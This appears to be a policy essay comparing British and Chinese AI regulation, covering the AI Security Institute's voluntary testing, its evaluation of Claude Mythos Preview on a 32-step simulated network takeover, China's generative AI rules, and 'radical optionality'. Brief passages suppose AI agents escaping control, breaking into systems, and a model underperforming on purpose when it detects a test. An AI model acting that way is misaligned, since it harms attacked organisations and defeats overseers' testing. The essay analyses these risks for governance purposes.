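The white paper's gap on frontier AI became harder to ignore as chatbots improved during 2023. Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced models, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By the end of 2025, the institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced systems.

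AISI tests models before release with their developers' agreement. At the Bletchley summit, several leading companies accepted the idea of government testing, but no British law requires them to hand over a model, answer questions about it or wait for the results. Developers have some reasons to cooperate because AISI has skilled staff, can draw on the knowledge of the security services, and finds flaws that developers would rather fix before criminals find them.

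AISI's access also depends on the US government, because most of the models are American. AISI began testing the latest generation in October 2026 after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). American export controls delayed the EU's access to Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and Britain has no legal protection against a similar delay for AISI.

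### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, shows what such access can produce. It included hacking puzzles in which the model had to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles.

The other part was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network and told the model to take it over, which required 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

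With only ten attempts, the success rate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an international expert report by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others (2026), cites the evaluation as evidence that models can carry out multi-step attacks on undefended networks, but notes that they cannot yet complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

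The result gave companies a good reason to improve their defences and let ministers check Anthropic's claims against an independent test. Even a worse result could not have stopped a release, because Anthropic could legally have ignored it. Anthropic had already decided to limit access to Mythos before AISI published anything. AISI has said from the beginning that it is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe and is not responsible for release decisions.

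### The frontier bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. Ministers then postponed the planned consultation. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

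In January 2025 Starmer said Britain would "test and understand" AI before regulating it. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that in December his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". Parker, who works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues that the lack of regulation makes testing harder because organisations that buy AI cannot examine the models inside it. AISI can examine some of these models, but hospitals and councils usually can't.

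A poll of 1,928 British adults for the institute found that 89 percent thought companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. The result probably overstates support for strict rules, because the question did not ask people to give up anything in particular and nobody can prove a product completely safe. The poll is better evidence that the government's caution about legislating did not come from the public.

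Pressure from Parliament grew during 2026. In February Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, used *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) to call for an end to the "wait and see, voluntary" approach. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee had examined what regulation people's rights might require in its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (UK Parliament).

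In November the House of Commons committee on business and science went further on frontier models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed that ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training or testing, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Developers had assured MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the committee found that each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

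Ministers have become more worried but have not yet accepted this. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not control. On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: a cabinet committee on AI, more money for testing and cyber defence, and an international agreement that he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but did not announce a frontier bill.

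The government intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours. This duty would fall mainly on organisations that might be attacked, such as hospitals, water companies and data centres. The government is considering whether to add ways to report near misses involving AI. Unless it does, the developer of an AI agent that escaped and attacked a hospital might have no duty to report the escape, even though the hospital would have to report the attack.

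### How China writes its rules

The Chinese government planned a general AI law in 2023 but has not passed one. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet, has worked with other ministries to issue separate rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes and similar content in 2023, generative AI later that year, labels on AI-generated content in 2025, and human-like AI services in 2026. In May 2026 it also published guidance on AI agents.

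Chinese ministries can issue these rules quickly because they don't need a vote in the legislature. China's generative AI measures took about four months from first draft to taking effect, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. When a product raises a new problem, officials usually add another rule or technical standard and leave the earlier rule in place.

The generative AI measures changed a lot between the April 2023 draft and the final text in July. Chinese companies were racing to build their own versions of ChatGPT, and some of the draft's requirements would have been impossible to meet.

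| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | The provider must guarantee that the data are accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop the output promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
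| Assessment before launch | All services for the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China cannot use the service |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no other law applies | No separate fines; existing laws apply |

Read literally, the draft would have banned every language model, because none produces only true statements. The final text requires companies to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it. Officials compromised on technical demands that companies could not meet, but not on the Communist Party's control of information. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens the state.

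A technical standard of February 2024 made the requirements measurable. Among other tests, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second limit keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. In effect, the standard sets a maximum rate for both wrongful permission and wrongful restriction, which neither the European Code of Practice nor California's law does. This is possible only because officials have decided in advance which answers are wrong, and nobody has a comparable list of questions that would reveal whether a model might escape human control.

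By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services. The rules evidently did not stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, though they may have discouraged smaller firms or delayed products. The rules also keep users from getting honest answers about subjects the Party censors.

### Human-like services and frontier risks

Chatbots that act as friends or partners raised a different worry, that people would become dependent on them. China's regulators published draft rules in December 2025 and the final measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The draft proposed, among other things, that:

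- the service remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use;
- a human take over the conversation if a user talks about suicide;
- children need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship;
- a provider carry out a security assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month.

The last trigger is based on the number of people who could be affected, whereas the EU and California use the number of operations in training. It suits harms that depend on use, since a small model can make a lonely teenager dependent as easily as a large one can. It would work poorly for a model that is dangerous before it has any users.

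The rules affected products before taking effect. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post. It is too early to know whether fewer people have been harmed, or how many users lost a service that helped them.

Chinese documents also address catastrophic risks, but they are mostly advisory. The second version of an official AI safety framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help make weapons, but it does not bind companies. In July 2026 the chair's statement from a government-hosted AI conference in Shanghai called for early warning systems, emergency response and international crisis management.

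The report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh is more specific. It comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of an annual event hosted by the Chinese government. Contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign researchers, and it states that it represents no country's position. It sorts risks by their urgency and potential consequences:

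| | Local consequences that people can correct | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and gradual adjustment |
| **Urgent** | Rapid response to stop the harm spreading | Tests and safeguards before release, if the harm would also be hard to reverse |

For the most serious cases, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting thresholds in advance and being able to shut a system down or return to an earlier version. They also say nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that superintelligence would remain controllable, and that work on it should proceed cautiously until it is shown to be safe. This position is close to the strong form of precaution, though it applies only to superintelligence and the advances that could lead to it.

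China's binding rules do not yet match this advice. The generative AI measures apply to services for the public and exempt research and internal use, so they would not cover a model that escaped during testing. The tests under these measures were designed mainly to detect forbidden content. China has shown that a government can regulate AI quickly and in detail, but its rules address harms that officials already knew how to recognise.

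### Capacity before rules

Britain's approach resembles a strategy that Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy rules for now, they argue, and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. The argument in Winter and Bullock rests on four assumptions:

1. AI as important as the industrial revolution could realistically arrive within ten years.
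2. Its abilities, benefits and risks, and the best way to handle them, are deeply uncertain.
3. Because it will have military as well as civilian uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building the ability to oversee it takes years, so governments cannot wait until it exists.

The second assumption is their reason not to write detailed rules yet. They cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The fourth assumption is their reason to start anyway, because hiring experts and arranging secure ways to share information cannot be done in an emergency.

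They recommend requiring developers to report to the government and publish non-sensitive information, then adding audits to check these disclosures. Governments should also protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, help developers secure their model weights, and pay enough to hire good specialists. The US Congress should not displace state laws until it has a replacement.

Winter and Bullock also want regulators, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have written a training-cost threshold of $100 million into California law. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature, which would have had to pass another bill.

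These measures would take companies little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Bullock (2026) cites AISI's early successes as an example of what a government can achieve by investing in talent. AISI's budget is about ten times that of its American counterpart. But Britain has adopted only part of the strategy. It has experts and tests, but it does not require reporting or audits and has no right of access to models. California, by contrast, requires developers to disclose information but has few specialists to assess it.

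Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make a related argument in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. When steam trains were new, officials feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators could easily focus on the wrong risks too. Waiting does not avoid this mistake, because the technology spreads in the meantime. They argue that governments have more than one chance to regulate AI, so they should write rules, gather evidence about how the rules work, and change them without embarrassment.

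Revising laws is hard because lawmakers who have fought for a compromise do not want to reopen it. Agencies therefore have to learn continuously and also improve how they learn, for instance by noticing when the evidence they collect never changes their decisions. China's regulators change rules quickly, but it is less clear that they learn from the results, since companies and the public have limited freedom to say that a rule has failed.

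If a model's release cannot be reversed, revising the rules afterwards is too late. The Commons committee listed weak safeguards for such models among ten weaknesses in the British system, and it wants the new regulator to be able to delay releases.

### If nobody uses the capacity

Money spent on capacity may be wasted, because transformative AI may never arrive. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 95 percent chance of waste would be acceptable, given the stakes. This reasoning works for an institute the size of AISI. The government gave it another £120 million in the autumn 2026 budget. If that money has a 5 percent chance of proving useful, it is worth spending as long as the benefit in that case exceeds £2.4 billion, and a single large cyberattack can cost that much. "Almost unlimited" spending is harder to justify, because extra money eventually buys very little and the same argument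 would support any project that might conceivably help.

Capacity can also go unused when officials detect a real danger but do nothing. In the earlier example of option value, waiting was better than immediate release if the regulator had more than a 19 percent chance of detecting a harmful technology, assuming it would block whatever it detected. If the regulator has an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm but only a 20 percent chance of then acting in time, its chance of stopping the harm is 16 percent, which is too low to make waiting worthwhile. Britain has spent heavily on detection, but better tests alone cannot make up for limited legal power to act.

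Winter and Bullock do not recommend broader emergency powers because they worry that governments will abuse them. They cite the US Department of War, which they think misused such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. Their fear is reasonable, but their recommendations leave out the power a government would want most in a crisis, which is to halt a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act addresses the risk of abuse by putting time limits on emergency orders and letting courts review the final ones.

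### If the arrangement suits the industry

Companies like this approach. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, welcomes the extra money for AISI and notes that techUK had asked for it. The same budget created a biosecurity programme for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access. In the poll Parker cites, 84 percent of people were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

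Good free testing benefits everyone, including the companies, so their support for it is not a reason to object. But AISI's dependence on the companies it examines is a concern. A developer that dislikes a harsh report can be slower to share its next model, and the staff who write the reports know this, which could tempt them to soften their findings. Nothing in the pattern so far shows that they have, and AISI's account of Mythos was hardly reassuring. Still, a legal right of access would remove that temptation and add little burden for developers who already cooperate.

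Industry support also makes capacity politically easier to build than rules. Winter and Bullock see this as an advantage and advise people who want stricter regulation to support their measures while continuing to campaign for more. That advice works only if capacity leads to rules. In Britain, capacity has also given ministers an answer when they are asked why there is no bill.

### If the moment to act goes by

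Radical optionality requires someone to decide when to stop preparing and start regulating. Bullock concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when.

Britain shows how the chance to legislate can pass even when officials notice the warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By the end of November, when Labour had been in office for about 29 months, the prime minister was talking about a tipping point. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks models could handle had doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, the tasks became more than 20 times as long during Labour's 29 months in office. The government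 responded to each warning with more money, another review or a stronger statement, and none of the warnings obliged it to introduce a bill.

Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs, as a possible remedy. For example, Parliament could decide now that if a model completes AISI's 32-step attack in most attempts against a defended network, its developer must restrict access until the most exposed organisations have repaired their systems. Lawmakers would then debate the threshold before a particular company had billions of pounds at stake.

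Such a rule would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, and a model might perform worse on purpose if it detected the test. The rule would also work only if AISI had access to the model, and at present a developer could avoid the trigger by declining the test.
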